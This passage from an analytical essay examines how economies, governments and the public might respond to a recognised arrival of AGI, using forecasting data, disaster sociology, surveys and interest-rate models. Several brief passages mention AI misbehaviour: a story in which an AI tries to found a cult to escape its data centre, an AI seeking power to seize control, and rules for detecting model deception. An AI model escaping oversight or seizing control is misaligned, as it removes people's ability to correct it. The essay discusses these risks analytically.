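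**How will the people who control it, and their rivals, act?** Everyone could know that AGI has arrived, and know that others know it, without knowing what anyone will do about it. The two governments in the earlier example would each restrict training only if the other did. Both will restrict it if they expect restraint, and both will race if they expect a race. Either outcome is stable, even if both governments know everything about the AI. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, argue that the benefits of AI depend on a security arrangement stable enough for rival powers to build institutions in which people keep real influence. Whether such an arrangement exists depends on the powers rather than on the AI. The computer scientist and novelist Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, was more pessimistic. He thought that progress would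 continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it, because each advance brings too large a competitive advantage to give up. This is an assertion about incentives, and governments have sometimes given up useful weapons, but AGI's arrival would not by itself refute it.

Recognising that AGI had arrived would not settle which goals are worth pursuing. Karger and colleagues asked economists and members of the public about six policies for an economy with advanced AI. The economists expected a federal job guarantee to raise labour force participation more than the other five policies, but only 13.7 per cent of them supported it, compared with 57.1 per cent of the public. Some of that gap probably comes from different beliefs about costs, but the economists' own forecasts did not determine their preferences. People who agreed on every effect of a job guarantee could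 still disagree about whether a state owes its citizens work.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025), which is sceptical of the whole idea of AGI, reaches a similar list. It sorts the uncertainties around AGI into nine kinds: conceptual, application, temporal, value, governance, economic, geopolitical, existential and ethical. It argues that companies and investors profit from this vagueness because nobody can check a promise about an undefined future. A recognised arrival would make some of these promises checkable, which would be a real gain. It would end the temporal uncertainty and, if people agreed on a definition, most of the conceptual uncertainty, but the other seven kinds would become more urgent.

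### News that makes the future harder to predict

People can learn something important and end up less certain. A small calculation with illustrative numbers shows how.

Suppose AGI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving this year. If it doesn't arrive, the future is ordinary. If it does, four futures are equally likely: ordinary, broad prosperity, concentrated power and loss of control. Before any news of AGI's arrival, the chance of an ordinary future is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 85 per cent, and the chance of each of the other three is 0.2 × 0.25 = 5 per cent.

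Information theory measures this kind of uncertainty by entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where the sum runs over the probabilities of all the outcomes. The unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, four equally likely outcomes have two, and a certainty has none. Before the news, the entropy is

−0.85 log₂ 0.85 − 3 × 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.20 + 0.65 = 0.85 bits.

| What people know | Ordinary | Broad prosperity | Concentrated power | Loss of control | Entropy |
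|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 85% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0.85 bits |
| AGI has not arrived | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 bits |
| AGI has arrived | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2 bits |

Averaged over both answers, the entropy after the news is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 bits, less than half of what it was. On average, learning the answer to a question never increases entropy, but a particular answer can. Here there is an 80% chance that people learn AGI has not arrived, which removes all their uncertainty, and a 20% chance that they learn it has, which more than doubles their uncertainty.

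The starting figure leaves out the doubt about the arrival itself. With that doubt included, the uncertainty before the news is 1.12 bits, still well below two.

The result depends on what people expect from AGI. Suppose somebody is 90 per cent sure that AGI would bring broad prosperity and divides the remaining 10 per cent equally among the other three futures. The entropy of their forecast falls from 0.79 bits before the news to 0.63 once they know that AGI is here. A confident optimist or a confident pessimist could therefore rightly say that the arrival had made the future clearer, though the two would have become more certain of opposite outcomes.

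A survey by Karger and colleagues shows something close to the first pattern. It asked for forecasts of the American economy, first without specifying how fast AI would progress, and then assuming "rapid" progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The economists' pooled forecast for the share of adults in the labour force in 2030 ran from 56.9 to 65.2 per cent (10th to 90th percentiles) without that assumption and from 53.1 to 64.4 per cent with it, a range about three points wider. Their forecasts for 2050 were more uncertain still. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, gives the economists' 80 per cent range for annual growth in the rapid scenario as 1 to 7 per cent. Growth of 1 per cent would feel like stagnation, while at 7 per cent the economy would double about every ten years.

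### What a clear arrival would make easier

Entropy measures how widely beliefs are spread, but officials mostly want to know what to do. The best argument for the hopeful view is that they can become less sure of the future and more sure of their next step.

A recognised arrival would end the argument about when AGI will come, which may underlie much of the disagreement about its effects. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares published forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth, which range from marginal to explosive. It attributes the difference largely to the fact that AI researchers expect AGI and most economists don't. If that is right, recognition would remove the main reason these experts disagree about growth.

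Karger and colleagues came close to testing this and got a different answer. Their respondents gave a probability for rapid progress as well as forecasts that assumed it, so the study could separate disagreement about how likely very capable AI is from disagreement about what it would do. Most of the disagreement about long-run economic outcomes came from the latter. This seems better evidence than a comparison of published forecasts, which often address different questions. It isn't decisive, though, because the respondents were only imagining a world with such AI, and people who lived in one might come to agree as they watched what it did.

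Even if experts still disagreed about the effects, recognition would reduce the value of waiting. Waiting is worthwhile when people might learn something that would change their decision and the delay does not do too much harm. Suppose a retraining scheme costs a government 10 units to set up. If AGI arrives within the year, the scheme saves 40 units if it is ready in time and 25 if it starts a year late. If AGI doesn't arrive, the scheme saves nothing.

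If AGI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving, acting now is worth 0.2 × 40 − 10 = −2 on average. Waiting, and paying for the scheme only if AGI arrives, is worth 0.2 × (25 − 10) = 3, so the government should wait. Once AGI has arrived, acting at once is worth 40 − 10 = 30 and waiting a year is worth only 25 − 10 = 15, so the government should act at once, even though its officials are as cautious as before.

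That calculation assumes that retraining works, which would still be uncertain after an arrival. If *q* is the chance that it works, and waiting a year would show whether it does, then acting now is worth 40*q* − 10 and waiting is worth 15*q*. The government should therefore act now only if *q* is above 40 per cent. It might not be, because several of the economists doubted whether such schemes could keep up with rapid automation, even though retraining was their favourite of the six policies.

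The arrival removes one reason to delay decisions, doubt about whether AGI will come, but may leave another, doubt about what it will lead to. Decisions become easier if they would be sensible in nearly every future that remains. A benefits office will probably need staff for a rush of claims whether AGI leads to prosperity or to concentrated power, and a regulator will want access to developers' safety tests in either case. Before the arrival, a finance minister could object to both measures on the grounds that AGI might never come. Decisions that depend on which future is coming, such as whether to let one company keep control of the system, do not get easier in this way.

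### Could the AI forecast the rest?

If AGI is as good as people at most cognitive work, they could ask it to forecast what remains uncertain. This is a more serious suggestion than it would have been in 2025, because AI forecasters have improved very quickly.

In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its ordinary users by April 2026 and its professional forecasters by mid-2027. It regularly compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of professionals on the same questions. The bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 by the summer. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time, so the result is a tie. Four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every individual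 bot.

In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The winning bot's developer spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concluded in July that AIs had likely matched superforecasters, people with a record of exceptionally accurate predictions, on a separate benchmark.

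These results show that AI can compete with the best people at forecasting events a few months away, but not how well either can forecast a world with AGI in it. The questions in Metaculus's spring tournament were all due to be settled by May, and the Cup covers four months, whereas many institutions need to plan over years. The scores are also relative. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a high hit rate means little if the questions are easy, so the only fair measure is to compare forecasters with each other. On a hard enough question, the best forecaster in the world might be only slightly better than a coin toss. Weather forecasts become random after about 15 days because the atmosphere is chaotic, which greater intelligence does not change.

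Agreement between AIs would also offer little reassurance. *Prompting for Policy* (2025) had a language model forecast economic figures while playing many different experts. For most of the forecasts, the middle half of the AI panel's answers lay within 0.001 percentage points of each other, roughly a hundredth of the spread among human forecasters. The panel's accuracy was broadly similar to theirs, so its much closer agreement did not reflect greater accuracy. A government that consulted a thousand copies of one AGI might likewise mistake a single opinion for a consensus.

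Forecasts can also change what they predict. Suppose a regulator will shut down a company's AI system if a trusted public forecast puts the chance of a serious accident this year at 50 per cent or more. The chance is 80 per cent if the system stays on and 10 per cent if the regulator shuts it down. Any forecast of 50 per cent or more is then too high, because it leads to a shutdown, and any lower forecast is too low, because the system keeps running, so no published figure can be correct, however intelligent the forecaster.

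The forecaster can escape by publishing both conditional figures, 80 per cent if the system stays on and 10 per cent if it doesn't. These are more useful to the regulator anyway. But after a shutdown nobody will ever find out whether the 80 per cent was right, and people who wanted the system to stay on can say that it was wrong. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, suggests that the real challenge may now be less to produce accurate forecasts than to work out how to use them. (Whether the public would believe them at all is a separate problem.)

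Rivals are also hard to predict because they react to forecasts on purpose. Suppose a defender can guard only one of two ports and an attacker can strike only one. If the defender's AI predicts a strike on the northern port and the attacker can guess that prediction, the attacker will strike the southern one. The attacker's safest plan is to choose at random, and then nobody can predict the target more than half the time. If only one side has AGI, it may do better than that for a while because people are bad at acting randomly, but the advantage could disappear if both sides have it.

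Even accurate forecasts would leave questions of value open. An AI might correctly forecast that a job guarantee would bring two million people into work and raise taxes by a certain amount, and even how many voters would be pleased with the result ten years later. Deciding whether the jobs were worth the taxes, and whether those future voters' satisfaction should settle the matter, would still require a value judgement. An AI could offer arguments about both questions, perhaps very good ones, but these would not be forecasts.

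### Vinge's wall

In his 1993 essay, Vinge drew a much more sweeping conclusion, that people must discard their models of history and economics once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress. Those models describe a world in which human beings make the discoveries and the decisions. He wrote that science-fiction writers had already come to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set their wildest inventions millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to minds greater than their own, whose actions they couldn't write about. Vinge thought that everyone else would meet the same wall. He did not think that greater intelligence was only a matter of speed, and asked whether a thousand years of thinking would ever bring a dog's mind to a human insight.

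Vinge claimed that people cannot foresee what would follow the arrival of superintelligence. If he is right, agreeing that it had arrived would not help them do so. He wrote that without superhuman minds there would only be more technical riches than anyone could absorb. An AGI that merely matched people would therefore not yet make the future unpredictable in his sense, and how soon that happened would depend on how fast its successors improved.

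Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* objects that people can know quite a lot about a mind greater than their own. Nobody at IBM could predict the moves of its chess computer Deep Blue, since anyone who could would have played as well as it did. But they could predict that it would try to win and that it would beat most opponents. To show that predicting moves is different from predicting outcomes, the article imagines a second player, RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random using the probabilities that a human spectator assigns to Deep Blue's possible moves. The spectator then has the same expectations about each player's next move, but should still expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A surprising move by Deep Blue probably relies on something the spectator missed, while a surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

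Vinge later put his claim more modestly. In a debate five years after the essay, he said that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past, and he willingly ranked several scenarios by likelihood (Vinge, 1998, *Singularity*). The economist Hanson found little to object to in that wording and accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable" (Hanson, 1998, *Singularity*).

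The chess example works well because IBM chose Deep Blue's goal and everyone knew what it was. People who had just recognised an AGI might be much less sure of its goals, and those goals would matter more the better it was at achieving them. Arbital offers a partial answer in the example of an alien machine. Someone who found it could recognise its superconducting cables as an efficient way to carry power without knowing what the power was for. Similarly, people could predict that a very capable AI would find energy and computing power useful for almost any goal. But that would be true of both an AI that was going to cure diseases and one that was going to seize control, so people could not use this prediction to tell which they had.

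## How the public would react

Most predictions of how the public would react to news of AGI are of panic, indifference or purposeful adaptation, in which people work out what the news means for them and change what they do, sometimes before anyone tells them to. No public has yet received such news, except possibly in September 2026, so most of the evidence comes from other shocks. The rest comes from what Americans have said and done about AI since the autumn of 2025.

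### Panic, and the fear of it

In everyday speech, panic is extreme and groundless fear. Sociologists who study disasters more often mean flight in which people drop even the strongest social norms, as when parents abandon small children to save themselves. Quarantelli (2001) concludes in *The Sociology of Panic* that such flight is very rare, usually involves only a handful of people and soon ends. Quarantelli co-founded the Disaster Research Center, an American institute that has studied floods, earthquakes and tornadoes since the 1960s. He told the sociologist Lee Clarke that he could hardly find more than a few marginal cases of panic in nearly 700 field studies (Clarke, 2002, *Panic*).

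Clarke describes a fire in 1977 that killed 165 people at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky. Roughly 1,200 people were in the cabaret room when the staff told them to leave, and most filed calmly towards two side exits. Once smoke and flames came in, some screamed, pushed or jumped over tables, but they did not shove weaker people aside. Clarke thinks more of them would have lived if they had felt the urgency sooner. Latané and Darley's students, who sat in a room filling with smoke, were also slow to feel the urgency.

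People also panic only when they see a way to escape. Quarantelli notes that people trapped in sunken submarines and collapsed mines don't panic, because they see no way out. People who heard that AGI exists would have no exit to rush for, except perhaps in financial markets, which he leaves to economists. His evidence concerns physical dangers that mostly pass within hours or days. It is good evidence that crowds would not stampede on hearing about AGI, but much weaker evidence about how people would react to months of dread.

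Most of the story of the best-known panic over an announcement is false. The panic supposedly followed Orson Welles's radio play *The War of the Worlds* on 30 October 1938, which told of a Martian invasion partly through fake news bulletins. Slate (2013) reports that a ratings service telephoned 5,000 households that evening and found only 2 per cent listening to the play, none of whom called it a news broadcast. The claim that the play frightened about a million people comes from a 1940 book by the psychologist Hadley Cantril. He relied on a survey taken six weeks later, after newspapers had spread the story of the panic, and he treated listeners who were "excited" or "disturbed" as if they had panicked.

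Quarantelli adds that Cantril's accounts of people fleeing came from newspapers rather than the survey, and that even in Cantril's own data only 12 per cent of the audience believed the broadcast at all. According to Prologue Magazine, many frightened listeners looked outdoors, tried another station or checked the radio listings in a newspaper, which are sensible ways to test an alarming claim.

A Swedish case is better documented, because researchers surveyed the audience systematically. A radio station broadcast a fictional news programme about a nuclear accident that had sent radioactive clouds over southern Sweden. Within an hour, other media were reporting widespread panic. The survey found that fewer than 10 per cent of the audience had believed the programme, fewer than 1 per cent had acted on it, and nobody had fled.

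However, reports of panic can themselves have effects. Salon's *America's original fake-news outrage* (2015), an extract from a book based on nearly 2,000 letters about Welles's play, argues that the newspaper reports caused far more alarm than the play did. The day after the broadcast, newspapers quoted a senator's promise to pass a law against such abuses. He mainly wanted to stop crime and horror programmes that he thought were harming children. Many letter-writers, including some who had apparently not heard the play, had similar complaints. If newspapers reported a panic about AGI, politicians might likewise respond to the reports, and people might use the occasion to demand things they had long wanted.

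Officials often expect panic even when there is none. Clarke and Chess (2008), in *Elites and Panic*, propose that elites can fear panic, cause it, or panic themselves. Their examples include the American anthrax attacks of 2001, and they call their argument "evocative, not definitive". *The influence of belief in disaster myths on first responders' decision-making* explains that disaster researchers now use "elite panic" for cases in which authorities hide information or impose harsh security measures because they fear a chaotic public. During the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, for example, the utility's representatives did not tell the public, or even government officials, how serious the accident was, because they wanted to limit panic. *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* cites critics who argue that exaggerated beliefs about looting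 after Hurricane Katrina served to justify a coercive response that led to many more deaths.

Elite panic seems a more realistic worry for AGI than public panic. A company or government with early proof could make the utility's mistake and withhold the evidence for fear of how people would react. That would delay the shared recognition that the hopeful argument depends on. It would also reduce trust in officials, and might tempt them to use emergency powers that the public's behaviour did not justify.

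### Reactions to extraterrestrial life

People usually learn of disasters through damage, which makes them unlike AGI. The discovery of life beyond Earth would instead arrive as news from experts about another kind of being. *How Will We React to the Discovery of Extraterrestrial Life?* (Kwon, Bercovici and colleagues, 2018) reports two online experiments with American adults. One asked participants to imagine that scientists had just found microbes beyond Earth and to describe, in random order, their own reaction and humanity's. The other gave each participant one of two real New York Times articles with the date removed, either a 1996 report of possible fossil microbes in a Martian meteorite or a 2010 report of the creation of a synthetic cell. Software then counted the words in their responses that expressed positive or negative feelings, and those about reward or risk.

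| What people wrote about | Positive | Negative | Reward | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reaction to imagined microbes (501 people) | 5.14% | 1.32% | 1.89% | 0.30% |
| Humanity's reaction, as the same people imagined it | 3.81% | 2.97% | 1.52% | 0.46% |
| Article on Martian fossils (256 people) | 4.69% | 0.52% | 1.33% | 0.26% |
| Article on a synthetic cell (249 people) | 5.10% | 2.01% | 1.88% | 1.05% |

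Positive words outnumbered negative ones in every case. Kwon and colleagues pooled people's own reactions to the imagined microbes, the reactions to the article on Martian fossils, and a word count of seven news articles from 1996 about the same fossils. They found an overall difference between positive and negative words of 0.98 standard deviations, which psychologists consider large.

The synthetic cell is probably a closer comparison for AGI than the Martian fossils, because people made it. Those who read about the cell used about four times as many negative words, and four times as many risk words, as those who read about the fossils, though they were still positive on balance. People also expected humanity to take the news much worse than they would themselves. If people think the same way about AGI, a calm public could share officials' mistaken belief that other people were panicking.

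Kwon and colleagues report that people who rated two statements directly saw more risk than reward in the discovery. But the paper describes a scale from 1 ("strongly agree") to 7 ("strongly disagree"). The averages were 4.00 for concern about risks and 2.52 for excitement about rewards, which on that scale would mean people were more excited than concerned. Either the description of the scale or the interpretation seems to be wrong. The interpretation fits better with a correlation elsewhere in the paper, where people who were keener to avoid disease scored higher on the risk statement.

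The comparison with AGI holds only for people's first reaction. Fossil microbes can't do anyone's job, and nobody who read about them had to decide anything. Kwon and colleagues warn that people might react very differently to intelligent aliens. The study makes it less likely that news about other beings would cause terror by itself. But a public that read such news, felt pleased and went back to work would also fit predictions of indifference.

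### Would people simply forget?

The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn illustrated that prediction in a 2022 story about the next few decades. In the story, somebody uses an AI to create a virus that kills about a thousand people, and another AI tries to found a cult that will free it from its data centre. People worry, but they forget the news as quickly as they would an oil spill or a cryptocurrency scam. Hobbhahn reasoned that news readers and the incentives of journalists had stayed the same even though AI had changed.

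Stefan Schubert, who studies how people think about the future, found this implausible. He has used the term "sleepwalk bias" for the tendency to underestimate how much people will do to avoid a disaster they can see coming. He replied that everyone understands oil spills, and that one spill doesn't make people expect ever larger ones. A thousand deaths from a new, poorly understood technology that gets more powerful every year would be far more frightening.

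In 2023 the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett extended the criticism to a whole group of stories about AI, which he thought assumed an "inattentive humanity". He pointed to President Biden's executive order on AI, a British summit on AI safety, hearings in Congress, and open letters from researchers. All of these came that year, when AI had done very little damage, so he expected much more attention once it did more.

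Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) provides a small test of Hobbhahn's prediction. The consultancy recorded spoken answers from 1,087 American adults between 23 March and 3 April 2026. One question described an incident in which Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women and more than 23,000 of children. The most common response was outrage and disgust, at 34 per cent, while 13 per cent said they hadn't heard of the incident. This result somewhat favours Schubert, although the question reminded people of the incident, and it is easier to express outrage when asked about it than to remember it unprompted.

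Barnett also expected governments to adopt broad safety rules that would become stricter and wider as AI improved and public fear grew. By December 2026 the record was mixed. The European Union had adopted its AI Act in 2024, and California had passed a law in 2025 that required the largest developers to publish their safety plans. But President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order, one of Barnett's main pieces of evidence, on his first day back in office in January 2025. In September 2026 the federal government reviewed GPT-6 Astra under a voluntary framework. A bill to ban superintelligence, introduced that month, had not become law, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Britain's prime minister had indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises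 international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

So regulation has not become steadily stricter, at least in the United States, where most of the leading laboratories are. In his most precise forecast, which has eight years left to run, Barnett gave a 60 to 90 per cent chance that the United States would adopt safety rules before 2035 that included sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models. His argument that the public would pay attention to AI has held up better than his forecast about governments. One can be right and the other wrong, because voters may care about AI without making their representatives agree on a law. He worried more about hasty, badly designed rules than about inaction.

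### COVID-19, recognised late and then all at once

The COVID-19 pandemic shows how quickly a public can react once it takes a threat seriously. The virus had been in the news since January 2020, but most Americans lived more or less normally until March. Then they changed their behaviour within weeks, mostly without orders.

Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, used mobile phone data to count customer visits to 2.25 million American businesses. Between the start of March and mid-April, visits fell by about 60 per cent. To find out how much of this was due to lockdowns, they compared similar businesses in the same commuting area but under different rules. For example, Moline and Rock Island in Illinois had stay-at-home orders, while neighbouring Davenport and Bettendorf in Iowa did not. Businesses on both sides of such borders lost most of their customers. The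 orders accounted for only about 7 of the 60 percentage points.

This method may underestimate the effect of the orders. If people in Davenport stayed at home partly because the Illinois order had frightened them, the comparison treats that as a voluntary choice. But visits had already dropped a long way before most orders took effect, and they rose by only about 5 per cent when governments lifted the orders. People also seem to have responded to the actual danger, rather than panicking or ignoring it. They cut back more where more people had died, and switched from crowded shops to quieter ones of the same kind.

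People might be as willing to adapt to AGI as they were to the pandemic in 2020, but they might not know how. Anyone could see that staying at home lowered the chance of infection, but it is much less obvious what a bookkeeper should do on learning that AGI exists. The usual suggestions are to save more and retrain, but neither is as certain to help.

In the first weeks after the World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic in March 2020, most Americans thought public health officials were doing an excellent or good job, according to a Pew researcher quoted by New Hampshire Public Radio (2025). Republicans and Democrats then diverged sharply and were still divided five years later. Pew Research Center's *5 years later America looks back at the impact of COVID-19* reports an October 2024 survey of 9,593 adults, in which 72 per cent said the pandemic had done more to drive the country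 apart than to bring it together.

In an article of the same title, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the centre's parent organisation, partly attributes this to fundamental differences over what people expect from government, how much risk they will tolerate and whom to put first. These are disagreements about values, so proof that the virus was real could not have settled them. Pew also blames growing partisanship, falling trust and other trends that began before 2020, and an AGI would arrive in the same divided country.

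### What Americans say about AI

Surveys find that the public is both worried and hopeful about AI. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 adults between 7 and 16 October 2025, asking how risky they thought AI would be for society and for them personally. As with the imagined microbes, people were less worried for themselves than for others. On a five-point scale, 48.6 per cent chose one of the top two points for society, but only 24.1 per cent did for themselves. When asked how beneficial AI would be for society, 25.5 per cent chose one of the top two points, and about half chose the middle answer, "somewhat beneficial".

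Democrats and Republicans gave almost identical answers about the risk to society (48.7 and 47.0 per cent). This is encouraging, but the two groups also broadly agreed in their ratings of health officials in March 2020.

Those questions concerned AI in general. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) covers systems closer to AGI. The firm surveyed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, after describing two kinds of AI to them. "Expert-level AI" performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and "Superhuman AI" is close to what others call superintelligence. Curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI according to 83 per cent of respondents, while 64 per cent thought the risk of systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways was a good reason not to. In total, 56 per cent said either that nobody should develop expert-level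 AI at all or that nobody should do so before confirming that people could control it and make it safe. For superhuman AI, the figure was 64 per cent. Three-quarters expected somebody to develop expert-level AI anyway.

The survey's wording may have made respondents more cautious. It said many researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. The survey was also published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. But even if the wording shifted the answers by ten points, most respondents would still not have wanted superhuman AI under current conditions.

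Slingshot Strategies asked a more neutral opening question: "Broadly speaking, can you say how you feel about artificial intelligence?" The largest group, 33 per cent, was concerned but had mixed feelings. Answers to other questions in the survey changed a good deal with the framing. People mostly opposed AI in warfare when the question was about Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its model for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. When they heard that AI had helped the US military identify over 2,000 targets in Iran, support for its use was the most common position. After hearing an executive warn that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs, 48 per cent expressed fear or firm opposition to replacing workers with AI.

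All three surveys took place before Astra's release, so none measures how people responded to the claims that AGI had arrived. They do suggest that lasting indifference is unlikely, since people who already worry about AI would probably not ignore a much stronger version. But people's answers change so much with the question that they are a poor guide to what people would want in the first month.

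### November 2026: votes and outages

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on some of these worries in 41 local measures across 10 states, by CNBC's count, that would restrict the building of data centres. They sided against the data centres in nearly all of them, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents mentioned electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

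These votes are better evidence than a survey because they had consequences. But such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, so the results can't show what the whole country thinks. Somebody who votes against a data centre because of their water bill may also have no opinion on AGI. Still, voters used ordinary institutions to resist a part of the AI industry that they could see and their town could refuse. After a recognised arrival of AGI, data centres would be an obvious target for people who had no other way to object.

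A week later, a run of technology failures drew attention to AI, the Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, and a network fault led to the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or caused by a cyberattack, and Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage.

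The suspicion had some basis. Organisations were hurrying to patch software flaws that AI had found, and hasty patches can themselves cause failures. The director of national intelligence blamed the agency's outage on such patching. That would make AI an indirect cause of the outage, which is very different from an AI attacking the country. It is also unclear how many people believed AI was involved at all. Inferring from the news coverage that the public was frightened would repeat the mistake made after the 1938 War of the Worlds broadcast.

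The episode is more relevant to what would happen after AGI arrived. Once everyone knew that a system existed which could cause a blackout or a bank failure, people could plausibly suspect it in every one. Suspicion spreads in minutes, but it can take investigators weeks to find the cause of an outage. Even calm, sensible people could blame AGI for many things it hadn't done.

### When people have something to do

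The evidence against mass panic is the strongest, because it comes from hundreds of real emergencies and two false alarms. The reactions to Martian fossils give some support to the idea that the public would be indifferent, but the surveys give little and the votes even less. The idea that people would adapt has the best behavioural evidence, which comes from shoppers in 2020 and, more tentatively, voters in 2026.

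These cases differ largely in what people could do. Shoppers could stay at home and voters could block a building, but people who read about fossil microbes could only take an interest. If that difference explains the reactions, the public's response to AGI would depend more on whether people saw something useful they could do than on how impressive the system was. People would probably act quickly where an employer announced redundancies or a company applied to build a data centre nearby. Elsewhere they might follow the news closely and worry about everyone else but change very little themselves, and officials could easily mistake that inaction for consent.

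The pandemic also suggests that early agreement would not last. Americans mostly agreed in the weeks when the main question was how to avoid a new danger, but divided as the question became who should bear the burdens. With AGI, that question could arise almost immediately, because the same system might cure one voter's disease and eliminate another's job.

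## Markets, firms and jobs

Recognition of AGI could by itself affect an economy while the technology was still spreading. Within hours of the news, investors could sell bonds and employers could leave vacancies unfilled, even if AI had not yet taken over a single task at their firms. Families could put off buying a house. These decisions depend on what people expect over the next ten or thirty years.

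### Why interest rates might rise first

The best-developed theory concerns the real interest rate, the interest rate minus expected inflation. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that this rate would rise if people came to expect either very fast growth or human extinction, because either prospect would give them less reason to save.

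The argument starts from a household deciding whether to lend one unit of consumption for a year. Extra consumption matters less to people who already have a lot, so a unit is worth *c*^(−γ) to a household that consumes *c*. The number γ measures how much the household dislikes uneven consumption over time. The household is also impatient, and discounts next year's satisfaction at a rate ρ. If its consumption grows at a rate *g* and the loan earns a real interest rate *r*, it is content with what it saves when the cost of lending equals the benefit:

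*c*^(−γ) = exp(−ρ) × exp(*r*) × (*c* × exp(*g*))^(−γ).

Cancelling *c*^(−γ) and taking logarithms gives

*r* = ρ + γ*g*.

With ρ = 1 per cent and γ = 1, expected growth of 2 per cent implies a real interest rate of 3 per cent, and expected growth of 10 per cent implies a rate of 11 per cent. At any lower rate, people would want to borrow against their higher future incomes, and their borrowing would push the rate back up.

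If there is also a yearly chance *p* of a catastrophe that nobody survives, the right-hand side of the first equation is multiplied by 1 − *p*, because lenders collect only if they are alive. This adds −ln(1 − *p*), or roughly *p*, to the interest rate, so a 2 per cent yearly chance of catastrophe adds about 2 percentage points.

The rate on a ten-year loan depends on average growth over the ten years. If people expect 2 per cent growth for five years and then 10 per cent for five, the average is 6 and the ten-year rate rises to 7 per cent immediately, five years before the boom. A one-time rise in output of 20 per cent would matter much less, adding less than 2 points to average growth over a decade. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Federal Reserve's blog, says the critical question is whether AI brings a one-time rise in productive capacity or lasting faster growth.

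Chow and colleagues support the theory with data from 89 countries, where real interest rates tend to be higher when forecasters expect faster growth. But to avoid outliers, they left out cases where expected growth changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys, so the data offer little direct evidence about a jump of eight points.

### Bonds, mortgages, public debt and shares

A bond that pays 100 units in ten years is worth 74 today at a real interest rate of 3 per cent and 35 at 11 per cent. If news of a coming economic boom raised rates that much, the bond's owner would lose more than half its value, and the owner of a thirty-year bond would lose nearly 90 per cent. Banks, insurers and pension funds hold many such bonds, and Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after a much smaller rise in rates.

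Higher interest rates would also affect home buyers. If the rate on a thirty-year mortgage rose from 6 to 14 per cent, the monthly payment on a $300,000 loan would rise from $1,799 to $3,555. A family that could afford only the old payment could borrow about half as much, and house prices would probably fall. Owners who had already fixed their rate would not pay more, but many could not afford to move.

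The American government owed more than $40 trillion by late August (Los Angeles Times, *Stocks slip on Wall Street under pressure from higher oil prices*, 2026). An extra 8 points of interest on that debt would eventually cost $3.2 trillion a year. Whether the government could afford this depends on whether the expected growth arrives. If its budget balances apart from interest, its debt grows relative to the economy at about *r* − *g*, which with γ = 1 is 1 per cent both before and after the news. But if the government has refinanced at 11 per cent and the economy still grows at 2 per cent, the debt would grow by more than half relative to the economy within five years.

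The effect on share prices is unclear even in theory. If we ignore the extra return that investors want for taking risks, a share is worth today's dividend divided by *r* − *g*, where *r* is the discount rate and *g* is the growth rate of dividends. Faster economic growth raises *g*, but it also raises *r* by an amount that depends on γ. The two effects cancel exactly when γ = 1. The same news would cut share prices by nearly three-quarters if γ = 2, and raise them if γ is below 1. A chance of catastrophe lowers share prices whatever the value of γ.

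| What people expect (ρ = 1%, γ = 1) | Real interest rate | Ten-year bond paying 100 | Share price (first row = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% growth | 3% | 74 | 100 |
| 10% growth | 11% | 35 | 100 |
| 2% growth, 2% yearly chance of catastrophe | 5% | 61 | 33 |
| 10% growth, 2% yearly chance of catastrophe | 13% | 29 | 33 |

The share column assumes that every company's dividends grow with the economy. In practice, a chipmaker might prosper while a law publisher lost most of its customers to AI.

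### Why rates might fall instead

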